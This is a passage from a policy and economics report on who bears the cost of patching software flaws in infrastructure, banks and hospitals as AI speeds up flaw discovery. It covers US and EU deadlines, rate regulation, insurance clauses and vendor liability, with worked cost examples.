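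Many organisations were already in that position in 2025. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which drew on more than a billion records of detected vulnerabilities. Organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and the share left untouched rose from 12 per cent to 16.

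Over the same period, the number of KEV flaw instances to fix rose by 78 per cent, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, according to figures that Sistany takes from Qualys, a research partner on the Verizon report. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days, but that median covers only the instances that staff closed. Between 60 and 70 per cent of KEV flaws were still open after a week, however well run the organisation was.

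If Verizon's percentages applied to the instances that Qualys counted, organisations fixed about 137 million in 2025, a fifth more than the 112 million they fixed the year before, but still fell further behind. The two data sets may not be directly comparable, and they cover organisations of every kind, not only infrastructure operators. They also end before Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, so AI's ability to find flaws cheaply can explain little of the decline in the share fixed, and it added work to a backlog that was already growing.

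### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, announced two critical flaws that could give an attacker full control of a server, and told users to prepare for a patch. Security researchers had found the bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a team at the security company Calif developed working exploits in 2026 with help from AI.

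In the hours before the patch came out on 21 October, operators knew they had a serious problem but could not fix it. Cybersecurity agencies in Europe, Australia, Japan and Britain urged them to update immediately or take their websites offline until they could, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Government websites go dark* (2026). The Dutch agency took its own site down as a precaution. A second Reuters report, in Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026), listed the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments among those that switched sites off. Finland suspended public online services, and Oxford City Council's website was unavailable, according to Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026).

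Beattie and colleagues left the option of switching a service off out of their model. They thought an operator that can do without a service probably should not be running it. But councils and ministries have shut down websites for a day that they evidently considered worth running. Switching off makes sense when a day's outage costs less than a day's expected attack losses. With a possible loss of $10 million and a 0.0002 chance of attack each day, the outage must cost less than $2,000 a day. If a wave of attacks pushed the chance to 5 per cent a day, the threshold would be $500,000. The cost of losing a council website for a day would be well below that, but the cost of losing access to a hospital's patient records might not be.

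Amazon detected an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). Mass activity began shortly after the patch came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), and by the end of the next day there had been millions of attempts (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). An operator that waited 11 days for other users to find faults in this patch would have taken a very large risk.

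Even so, the initial wave of mass break-ins that Whittaker had expected did not come. The largest hosting companies had received fixes in confidence before the announcement, and the flaws were hard to exploit. On 21 October the security company watchTowr was seeing many attack tools written with AI, but none had yet worked, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). But within days, hackers with links to China broke into 24 firewalls, devices that filter network traffic, in four countries and reached a network connected to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026).

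The cost of the repair depended heavily on how well an operator knew its own systems. Joviane Jardim of the security company Detectify told Greig that an organisation that knew where all its PHP ran faced "an afternoon of updates". The others had to look for it in old marketing sites, hosting control panels and devices with PHP built in. WordPress's automatic updates did not install the fix, so many site owners first had to find out who was responsible for PHP on their server. Jardim estimated that about half of all PHP websites were running older versions for which the project issued no patch. Their owners had to either upgrade to a newer version, which can break a site built for the old one, or leave the flaw unpatched.

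### What the deadlines require, and of whom

The US government has moved away from a single deadline. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directive whose three-day limit takes effect on 7 December, cites as one reason that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Agencies answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw: whether it is in the KEV catalogue, whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives total rather than partial control of the system. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the outcome for each of the 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to five rules.

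| Time allowed | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for intruders | KEV flaws that give total control, if the system is exposed or attackers can automate the attack |
| 3 days | Flaws on exposed systems that attackers can automate, if they are in the KEV catalogue or give total control, but not both |
| 14 days | All other KEV flaws, and flaws outside the catalogue on exposed systems that attackers can automate or that give total control, but not both |
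| 60 days | Flaws outside the catalogue that meet only the exposure test, or that attackers can automate on unexposed systems |
| Next scheduled upgrade | Flaws outside the catalogue, on unexposed systems, that attackers cannot automate |

The three-day groups contained only 1 per cent of the flaw instances CISA analysed at one large civilian agency, according to the security company Tenable. Agencies probably save money on the last group, because they can install those patches during work they had already planned. That matches the timing model, in which a short deadline is wasteful for flaws that attackers are unlikely to use.

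The 1 per cent will be expensive, however. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out CISA's recommended timetable for flaws that need a check for intruders. Within two hours of a flaw entering the KEV catalogue, an agency should work out whether the strictest deadline applies and call in its response team. Within 24 hours it should save the evidence in the machines' memory, which disappears when they lose power, and only then install the patch. It has until the end of the third day to analyse the evidence and write a report. To meet this timetable, an agency needs staff on call at nights and weekends, or must pay a contractor to provide them.

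An agency can sometimes gain time by disconnecting a system from the internet. For an automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control but is not in the KEV catalogue, disconnecting extends the patching deadline from three days to 60. If the same flaw is in the catalogue, the deadline stays at three days. The directive assumes that a patch or mitigation exists. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* reports that CISA tells agencies to contact it if they would have severe difficulty installing a specific patch.

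The directive binds federal civilian agencies, but not national security systems or certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence community. It applies to contractors only through their contracts, which agencies must now review. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made similar rules mandatory for cloud providers from 7 December. A private water company or hospital has no obligation under either set of rules unless it has such a federal contract.

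The North American power grid has had a binding patch rule for years. Standard CIP-007 of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the grid's reliability regulator, gives a utility up to 35 days to evaluate a newly released security patch, then another 35 days to install it or write a dated plan for mitigating the flaw. The rule covers control systems that the standards class as having a high or medium impact on the high-voltage grid, but not low-impact systems or most local distribution networks.

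Grid control systems may justify a longer delay than three days, because they should not be reachable from the internet and a patch that fails on one of them could cut off power. If the daily chance of attack in the earlier example were a tenth as high, the best delay would be 23 days, at a cost of about $5,600. Waiting 70 days would cost $14,000, which is worse but not disastrous. The rule's greater weakness may be that it lets a utility use a mitigation plan to put off a patch for much longer.

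The European Union's NIS2 directive takes a third approach. Article 21 requires essential entities, which include many infrastructure operators, to have procedures for handling vulnerabilities. Sistany points out that it does not require them to fix any particular flaw by a set date.

### When the operator has to replace the equipment

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a problem that operators may not be able to patch in the usual way. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack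 by quantum computers. Both companies still brought forward their own move to those standards, to the first half of 2027.

The wolfSSL flaw was a programming mistake, and its developers could correct it without changing anything else. Better code can't fix a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, so engineers have to replace the algorithm. Both devices in a connection must support the new algorithm before either can drop the old one. A web browser can get the new algorithm in a routine update, but an electricity meter or valve controller may have the old one built into its chips, or too little memory for the new standards' larger keys and signatures. The operator then has to replace the device.

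In its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* of July 2024, well before the December announcement, the White House estimated that moving federal agencies' priority systems to the new standards would cost about $7.1 billion, in 2024 dollars, from 2025 to 2035. The estimate excludes national security systems and privately owned infrastructure. Private owners would have to pay their own costs or recover them from customers where regulators allow it.

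That estimate allowed ten years for the work. Much equipment wears out in that time, and an operator can choose a model with the new cryptography when it buys the replacement. A faster timetable removes part of that saving because more equipment must be replaced before it wears out. Suppose a utility has 2,000 controllers that cost $15,000 each and last 15 years. If it must replace them all after ten years, it loses a third of their useful life, worth about $10 million, on top of the cost of installing the new ones early.

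Some operators may face such a timetable soon. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Until somebody names the weak algorithms, an ordinary utility cannot tell which devices to replace first. It can still list the cryptography each device uses and stop buying equipment that does not support the new standards.

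## Which operators can pass the cost on, and which cannot?

Suppose an operator hires one more engineer to keep up with patches, at $150,000 a year for salary, benefits and tools. Whether it can pass that cost on depends on the rules that govern what it may charge. A large electric utility can usually add the cost to its customers' bills after a delay, but a rural hospital often cannot raise its prices at all.

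The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that federal agencies should help obtain security tools. These operators are all small, but they struggle to pass costs on for different reasons.

### Electric utilities with shareholders

An investor-owned electric utility usually has a monopoly on delivering power in its area, so regulators set its prices. State regulators decide what households pay for local delivery. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets rates for interstate transmission and oversees wholesale power sales. Both usually start from the utility's costs. In simplified form, the revenue a regulator allows for a year is

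*R* = *O* + *D* + *T* + *r* × *B*.

Here *O* is operating expenses, *D* is depreciation and *T* is taxes. *B* is the rate base, meaning the part of the utility's investments that it has not yet written off, and *r* is the return the regulator allows on it.

The engineer's salary is part of *O*, so the utility can recover it but earns no profit on it. A replacement controller goes into *B* and earns a return every year until the utility has written it off. The utility therefore has a financial reason to replace equipment even when patching it would be cheaper for customers. Regulators can stop the utility from recovering wasteful spending, but they may find it hard to judge whether a ten-year-old controller needed replacing.

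Recovering the cost also takes time. Rates normally stay fixed until the regulator decides the utility's next rate case. A case often takes most of a year, and a utility may file one only every few years. Suppose a utility with a million customers hires 20 engineers, for a total of $3 million a year, two years before its new rates begin. Its shareholders pay the first $6 million, unless the regulator lets the utility record the cost and collect it later. After that, each customer pays $3 a year. The utility therefore has some reason to put off hiring until the next rate case is close.

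In 2021, Congress directed FERC to create an incentive for utilities to spend on cybersecurity, which FERC did in Order No. 893 of April 2023. According to FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives*, a utility may treat eligible spending as an investment by adding it to its rate base, recovering it over up to five years, and earning a return on the part it has not yet recovered.

To qualify for the incentive, spending must be voluntary and materially improve security. The incentive ends if the spending later becomes mandatory. Much of the patching on the grid's more important control systems does not qualify, because the reliability standard CIP-007 already requires it. The spending must also differ materially from what the utility was doing more than three months before it applied, and the utility's yearly reports must separate improvements from ongoing maintenance. A new laboratory for testing patches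 might qualify, but more hours for the existing team probably would not.

No utility had applied for the incentive by 27 September 2024, according to *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. It is unclear whether any has applied since. The firm thought the incentive was too small to be worth the effort. It expected most eligible investments to be in the low millions of dollars and warned that legal fees could exceed the benefit if anyone contested the application.

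A rough calculation supports that view. If a utility spends $3 million, recovers it in five equal yearly parts and earns 7.5 per cent on the balance at the start of each year, it collects $675,000 in returns. If it pays 7 per cent a year to raise the money, most of that return covers the cost of financing, and the utility gains about $45,000 over the five years, before any legal fees.

The incentive would be worth much more to a utility with fixed rates, which would otherwise never recover the $3 million. But many transmission owners have federal rates that a formula updates every year, so they recover new costs fairly quickly without the incentive.

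Some electricity companies cannot pass the cost on this way. Order No. 893 excludes spending tied to sales at market-based prices, unless the seller files a separate rate based on its costs. Without such a rate, the owner of a power station that sells at market prices can recover the engineer's salary only if prices rise, for example because its competitors face the same expense.

### Water systems and the size of the customer base

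The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which supply the same homes all year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), 81 per cent of these systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and together they supply only 7 per cent of customers. That makes about 40,000 small systems, averaging roughly 570 people each. Fewer than 10 per cent of systems serve 10,000 people or more, but these supply 84 per cent of customers.

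The table shows the cost per connection of staff to patch a water system's software, assuming 2.5 people per connection. In the third column, every system has one full-time engineer. In the fourth, the city hires 20 engineers and each small system buys a tenth of an engineer's time from a contractor.

| People served | Connections | One engineer, cost per connection a year | Staff matched to size, cost per connection a year |
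|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | $0.38 | $7.50 |
| 3,300 | 1,320 | $114 | $11 |
| 570 | 228 | $658 | $66 |

In the smallest system, hiring a full-time engineer would more than double a household's $600 annual water bill, so no system of that size would do it. Even with the contractor, its customers each pay almost nine times as much as the city's customers. A small system has fewer devices to patch, but testing a patch takes as long for one pump as for a hundred.

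Tisdale (2026), a former White House and congressional security adviser, told a House subcommittee in May that small communities pay three to five times as much per resident for security tools as large ones do. She was arguing for more federal help, and her figure covers tools, not repair work. The example suggests that the difference for repairs could be smaller or larger, depending mainly on how easily a system can share staff with its neighbours.

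Many small systems also have nobody who could take on the work. Hill (2026), general manager of the utility in Russellville, Alabama, testified for the National Rural Water Association that its 26 employees run both the drinking water and sewage systems, with no in-house engineers. Tisdale described smaller places where one operator, sometimes with a part-time helper, runs the plant, reads the meters and answers the phone. Corman (2026) said in House testimony that water utilities' staff often have minimal security training.

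Most publicly owned systems have no shareholders to absorb a cost. A town council or an elected or appointed board sets the rates and can in principle pass the whole cost to customers, but many of those customers vote in local elections, and some cannot afford to pay more. State law can add limits. California's Proposition 218 bars water charges above the cost of providing the service. That cost includes patching, but a majority of affected property owners can still block an increase by written protest.

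If the board does not raise rates, it has to take the money from other work, such as replacing pipes, or leave the patch uninstalled, which exposes customers to the risk of an attack. Corman said in May that attackers had not yet exploited water systems' weaknesses at scale. Two months later, reports described cyberattacks on water systems in at least seven states.

Borrowing helps utilities pay for equipment, but it is a poor way to pay salaries, which fall due every year. In 2024 Russellville replaced a control system more than 25 years old with a loan from a State Revolving Fund, a government programme that lends to water systems on favourable terms. The $1 million drinking water loan, with $138,000 of local money, also paid for other projects, including water main repairs. Tisdale noted that these loans can run for up to 40years, much longer than an industrial controller lasts, so customers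 could still be repaying the loan for a controller long after the utility had discarded it.

Large systems do not always spend enough either, although they can spread the cost. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general assessed 1,062 water systems in 2024 and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97 of them, which serve about 26.6 million people. The survey covered only systems serving 50,000 people or more, according to the Congressional Research Service, although Tisdale cited it while arguing that rural systems are especially fragile. Any system in the survey could hire the engineer for $7.50 a connection or less, so the vulnerabilities probably have more to do with priorities or management than with cost.

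### Rural hospitals and fixed payments

Hospitals usually cannot add a patching charge to a patient's bill. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people and some disabled people, pays most hospitals a fixed amount for each admission, based mainly on the diagnosis and treatment. The government updates these amounts each year using an index of wages and other prices, which rises when engineers' wages rise but not when a hospital has to employ more engineers.

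State Medicaid programmes, which cover people on low incomes, set the rates they pay. Private insurers negotiate rates in advance, often for several years. A rural hospital may have some bargaining power if an insurer needs the only hospital in the area, but it has few patients to offer and must wait for the next contract to negotiate a higher rate.

Critical access hospitals, which are rural hospitals with no more than 25 inpatient beds, are the main exception. Medicare pays them 101 per cent of the allowable cost of treating its patients, less a programme-wide 2 per cent cut. If those patients account for 40 per cent of a hospital's costs, Medicare would cover about $59,000 of the engineer's $150,000. The hospital would have to get the other $91,000 from payers whose rates do not rise with its costs, or from its own surplus. Private Medicare plans can negotiate different terms, so the hospital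 recovers less as more of its patients join them.

Suppose the hospital takes in $30 million a year and keeps 1 per cent of it, or $300,000. Employing the engineer would use up about 30 per cent of that surplus, compared with half at a hospital of the same size that receives only fixed payments.

The consultancy Chartis estimated in early 2025 that 46 per cent of rural hospitals were losing money on their operations. Such a hospital has to cut something else or go without the engineer, unless somebody outside it pays. Some rural hospitals belong to counties or special districts that can levy a tax, so local taxpayers may pay for the patches.

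### Community banks and the suppliers they cannot easily leave

Unlike an electric utility whose rates are set by the state, a community bank can raise its fees, charge more for loans or pay less interest on deposits, but customers may move to a bank that does not. A bank with $250 million in deposits could cover the engineer's salary by cutting the interest rate it pays on them by 0.06 percentage points. A bank with $250 billion in deposits could hire 100 such engineers by cutting its rate by 0.006 points.

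Outside companies do much of a small bank's patching. Most community banks buy their main systems, which keep the accounts and process payments, from companies called core providers. Three of them, FIS, Fiserv and Jack Henry, served more than 70 per cent of the banks in a 2022 survey, and Fiserv alone served 42 per cent, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers*.

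This arrangement can make repairs cheap, because one provider can fix a system that thousands of banks share. According to PYMNTS's *FinTechs and Community Banks Tell OCC to Open the Data Pipes*, Fiserv similarly defended core providers in general by arguing that they spread development costs over thousands of clients. If Jack Henry spent an extra $10 million a year on repairs and divided it equally among the 7,400 institutions reported in Pape (2026), *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions*, each would pay about $1,350, less than 1 per cent of the engineer's salary.

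But the provider decides how much of its costs to pass on and how quickly to make the repair. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, acknowledged that consolidation among providers can reduce community banks' negotiating power (OCC, 2025). Switching is also expensive because providers charge fees for moving a bank's data to a competitor, according to PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026). A bank may therefore have little choice but to pay a higher price.

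Banks often cannot check their IT provider's work either. Pape's *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (2026) reports that only 58 per cent of community and midsize banks in one survey had the right to audit their provider. Dortch's *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* (2026), which summarises advice from the community bankers' association, warns that a bank may not have time to protect itself if its vendor is slow to report a flaw.

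US supervisors still hold a bank responsible for operating safely when it hires a third party, according to their 2024 guidance, described in regreport.info's *Joint guidance offers approach for managing third-party relationship risks at community banks* (2024). American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many small banks, requires an effective patch management programme. A bank's supervisor can therefore criticise it for a delay that its provider caused.

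Supervisors have been slower to say how much faster banks should patch because of AI. In May 2026 the European Central Bank told the banks it supervises to speed up their fixes, while US regulators had set no formal expectations, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that the Fed was working closely with the industry to understand how banks use AI to find and patch flaws (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*).

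US regulators may move some of the burden to core providers. In September they proposed supervising these providers more closely, saying that they sometimes gave banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Many banks had asked the OCC to divide oversight work more evenly between banks and providers, according to American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked*. Closer supervision could make repairs faster and easier to check, but it would not stop providers from charging banks for the extra work.

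### Does insurance depend on how fast an operator patches?

Cyber insurance covers losses from an attack, such as lost income and the cost of restoring data. It does not normally pay for routine patching, but insurers can penalise an operator that patches slowly.

Chubb, a large insurer, wrote such a penalty into some policies before Mythos Preview existed. Its "neglected software exploit" clause gives full cover for the first 45 days after a flaw appears on the public list. After that, a policyholder that has not installed the patch bears a growing share of any loss an attacker causes through that flaw.

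An office with automatic updates can easily meet a 45-day patching limit. A utility that can stop a pump only twice a year might wait six months, so it would lose insurance cover on the equipment that costs most to patch. It could pay for an extra shutdown or accept more of the risk itself.

It is unclear how common these clauses have become, or whether AI has changed what insurers charge. The community bankers' guide that Dortch describes advises banks to review their insurance before an AI-related incident.

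### What operators have measured so far

No operator or trade association seems to have published a measurement of how much AI-found flaws have added to its budget. Russellville's loan is real spending, but the utility replaced its control system in 2024, and Hill testified in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Earlier that month, AMWA (2026), the association of large water utilities, told the Senate that worsening cyber threats required "ongoing and sustained investment", but this was an argument for funding and did not measure added costs.

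The cost is hard to isolate because the same engineers install every patch, whether a person or an AI found the flaw. An operator could compare its patching hours before and after April 2026, but it would also have to allow for new equipment, shorter deadlines and the backlog that was already growing in 2025.

Investor-owned utilities will probably produce the first good figures on what patching costs. To recover higher costs, they have to document them in a rate case, where regulators and customer groups can challenge the numbers. Most small water systems and rural hospitals have no comparable reason to record their patching costs, so the best evidence may come from the operators that can most easily pass the cost on.

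## Why do software makers not bear the whole cost?

An operator that cannot raise its prices can rarely recover its repair costs from the vendor whose product had the flaw. The vendor usually pays for writing the patch, while its customers pay to install it and bear the losses from any attack that happens before then.

This split affects what vendors decide to repair. Suppose a manufacturer finds a flaw in a new pump controller just before launch, and fixing it would cost $50,000 in engineering and delay. If the manufacturer ships the controller anyway, there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody else will find the flaw and the manufacturer will have to spend $60,000 on a patch. Its expected cost is only $18,000, so it ships the controller with the flaw. But if customers buy 2,000 controllers and pay $1,800 to patch each one, as in the earlier pumping station example, their expected cost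 is $1.08 million, even without an attack. With these invented figures, the manufacturer would fix the flaw before launch if it had to pay just 3 per cent of its customers' costs.

### How the cost reaches the customer

Most software licences disclaim responsibility for defects or cap what a customer can claim, often at about the price of the product. Delta Air Lines estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 cost it about $500 million, but CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let it pursue a claim of gross negligence, to which such caps often do not apply. A small water utility could hardly afford such a lawsuit.

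Customers could in theory pay more for a safer product, but they cannot see how many flaws a program contains. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained the consequence with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Half the cars are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a vendor that tests its software thoroughly has trouble charging more for it, because buyers can't tell that it is safer.

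Outside testing helps only if the tester has a reason to be strict. Anderson criticised Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory and can look for a lenient one.

Software makers also profit more from releasing a product early than from taking care over it. Once customers have built their systems around a product, switching is expensive, as community banks have found with their core providers, so a vendor gains a lot by reaching the market first. Anderson thought it was often perfectly rational for a company to decide that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

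His evidence that liability changes behaviour came from cash machines. When a US customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there became careless. US banks suffered much less fraud although they spent less on security.

Other differences between the countries may explain part of that result. Cash machines are also a simpler case than industrial software, because the bank controlled the whole system. A utility depends on the vendor to write a patch, but usually has to install it on its pumps itself. If either of them bore the whole cost, the other would have little reason to do its part.

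### When vendor and customer keep different schedules

*Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models this problem as a game between a vendor and a firm that uses its software. The vendor first decides how often to release patches. Frequent releases cost the vendor more to prepare, but delays damage its reputation. The firm then decides how often to install the patches, weighing the cost of each installation against the risk of attack.

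One study found that the combined cost to the software maker and the firm using its software is lowest when the firm installs each batch of patches as soon as it comes out. But each considers only its own costs, so they may settle on different schedules.

A simplified version shows how this happens. It uses these quantities:

- λ is the number of new flaws a month.
- *T* is the number of months between releases, and each release costs the vendor *R*.
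- *U* is the number of months between installations, and each installation costs the customer *F*.
- *r* is the monthly damage to the vendor's reputation from each flaw that has no patch yet.
- *d* is the customer's expected monthly attack loss from each flaw while the flaw is secret.
- *D* is the same loss after the patch is out, which is higher because attackers can study the patch.

On average, a flaw waits *T*/2 months for its patch, and the patch then waits (*U* − *T*)/2 months for installation. The monthly costs are therefore

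vendor: *R*/*T* + ½λ*rT*

customer: *F*/*U* + ½λ*dT* + ½λ*D*(*U* − *T*).

Suppose there are 10 new flaws a month, with *R* = $4,000, *r* = $800, *F* = $90,000, *d* = $375 and *D* = $2,000. The vendor's cost is lowest if it releases patches every month, but the customer's cost is lowest if it installs them every three months, so two of every three batches sit uninstalled while attackers study them. If both followed a four-month schedule, their combined cost would fall by about a fifth.

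The vendor would not choose that schedule voluntarily, because slower releases hurt its reputation. If it had to pay $60,000 towards each installation, it would want fewer installations and would choose the slower schedule. The customer would then pay only $30,000 each time, so it would install every batch.

| Arrangement | Vendor's monthly cost | Customer's monthly cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
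| Monthly releases, installation every three months | $8,000 | $51,900 | $59,900 |
| Shared four-month schedule, vendor pays $60,000 per installation | $32,000 | $15,000 | $47,000 |

The vendor loses $24,000 a month under the shared schedule, and the customer gains about $36,900. If the customer paid the vendor an extra $30,000 a month for support, both would be better off. A support contract that includes installation for a fixed fee works roughly this way, but a vendor would find it hard to offer one to thousands of customers who can each stop their equipment at different times.

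Cavusoglu and colleagues found that cost sharing alone can make the release and installation schedules match and achieve the lowest combined cost. Liability alone, where the vendor pays part of the losses from attacks, achieves that cost only if the schedules already matched. Compensation weakens the customer's reason to install patches. If the vendor in the example paid half of all attack losses and kept releasing patches every month, the customer would install them every four months instead of every three, and the combined cost would rise to about $62,400. A vendor that foresaw this might change its own schedule too, which this calculation leaves out.

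### What AI changes in the model

The shared schedule saves money in the example because a secret flaw is much less dangerous than one with a public patch. If attackers with AI could find secret flaws as easily as patched ones, *d* would rise to $2,000. Holding patches back until customers were ready would then no longer protect anyone, and the shared four-month schedule would cost $79,500 a month, compared with $68,000 for the separate schedules.

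However, AI also makes published patches more dangerous. Kevin Jones, head of information security at the drug company Bayer, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* that firms used to have seven to ten days to test and spread a patch for a flaw with no known exploit. Vendors had told him that attackers now needed six hours and 40 minutes. That raises *D*, so it becomes more valuable to install patches as soon as they are released. In the example, a shared schedule is sure to beat separate ones if *D* is greater than *d* + *r*, so the better choice depends on which kind of attack AI speeds up more.

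The effect of a larger number of flaws is easier to predict. If there were four times as many, both parties in the example would halve the time between their rounds of work, and their costs would double. A plant that can shut down only twice a year cannot shorten that interval, so its losses would rise faster.

The vendor may also lose control of its schedule. Under Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws, the vendor could not hold those patches for four months to suit its customers unless Anthropic agreed to an exception.

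The model also includes only one vendor. When the flaw is in a library such as wolfSSL, a cost-sharing contract between a controller manufacturer and a utility does not make the library's developers fix it any faster.

### What Europe will make vendors pay for

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network. It gives vendors two sets of duties that start 15 months apart. It excludes medical devices because separate EU rules cover them, so it does little for much of a hospital's equipment.

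The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. A manufacturer must send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This duty does not require the manufacturer to write a patch.

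That obligation starts on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security firm SCHUTZWERK, explains that products with longer expected lives need longer support. A manufacturer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

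The patching duty does not cover products sold before that date unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially, and an ordinary security update does not normally count as a substantial modification. A controller that a utility buys in November 2027 could run until 2042 without the Act requiring a patch for it. Utilities therefore have a reason to postpone purchases by a few weeks if they can, or to write the same duty into the contract.

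Even for new products, the Act leaves installation to the customer. A manufacturer may stop fixing an old version if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without additional costs. SCHUTZWERK reports that the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 counts new hardware as an additional cost, but not the ordinary work of testing and configuration. In the pumping station example, that ordinary work accounted for the whole $1,800 per controller.

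The guidance is stricter about why a vendor may delay. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a manufacturer can weigh the danger of a flaw against a genuine reason to wait, such as avoiding an unnecessary shutdown of a critical system. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's willingness to take risks are not enough on their own. The manufacturer of the flawed pump controller could not defend its decision just by showing that shipping was cheaper.

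Europe's revised Product Liability Directive covers harm that has already happened. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Freshfields notes that a missing security update can count as a defect if the manufacturer could have supplied it. Licence terms cannot exclude this liability.

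But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property used solely for business. If an attacker used an unpatched controller to contaminate drinking water, people who fell ill might claim against the controller's manufacturer. The utility could not use the directive to recover the cost of its engineers' overtime or lost pumping.

### What US law leaves to the contract

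In the United States, the contract between vendor and customer usually determines who bears the cost. State commercial law lets a vendor disclaim implied promises of quality if the wording is conspicuous. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses from a defective product, such as the cost of patching. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software vendors liable for failing to take reasonable care, but Congress did not pass such a law.

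Medical devices again have separate rules. Since 2023, manufacturers seeking US approval for devices that can connect to the internet have had to show how they will monitor and patch flaws. This helps hospitals with new equipment but not with older scanners and infusion pumps.

| Rule | When it applies | What the vendor must do | What the operator still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Since 11 September 2026, including older products | Report flaws that attackers are using | The same costs as before |
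| Cyber Resilience Act, patching | Products sold from 11 December 2027 | Supply free security updates during the support period | Testing, installation and downtime |
| Product Liability Directive | Products sold from 9 December 2026 | Compensate individuals for injury and some private losses | Its own business losses |
| US contract law | Now | Keep the promises in the contract | Whatever the contract leaves out |

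Michael Price of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that Europe was trying to force responsibility "upstream", while the US approach often left users to defend themselves. He wanted more US regulation but worried that too much would slow innovation. VulnCheck might gain from either approach, since both vendors and their customers buy vulnerability data.

Vendors would probably pass much of any new cost on to customers through higher prices, but customers could still gain. In the pump controller example, recovering the $50,000 repair from 2,000 buyers would add $25 to the price of each controller, while leaving the flaw in would cost each buyer an expected $540. Customers are less likely to gain when a product has few buyers or a flaw is unlikely ever to matter, because the repair could then cost more than it saves.

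Large customers can get some of this protection by contract. CISA's June directive requires federal agencies to review their contracts, and Sistany considers this the fastest way to influence what vendors ship because it needs no new law. A town with one pumping station has much less bargaining power, though it might benefit if vendors gave every customer the support they had promised the government.

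### The flaws a vendor already knows about

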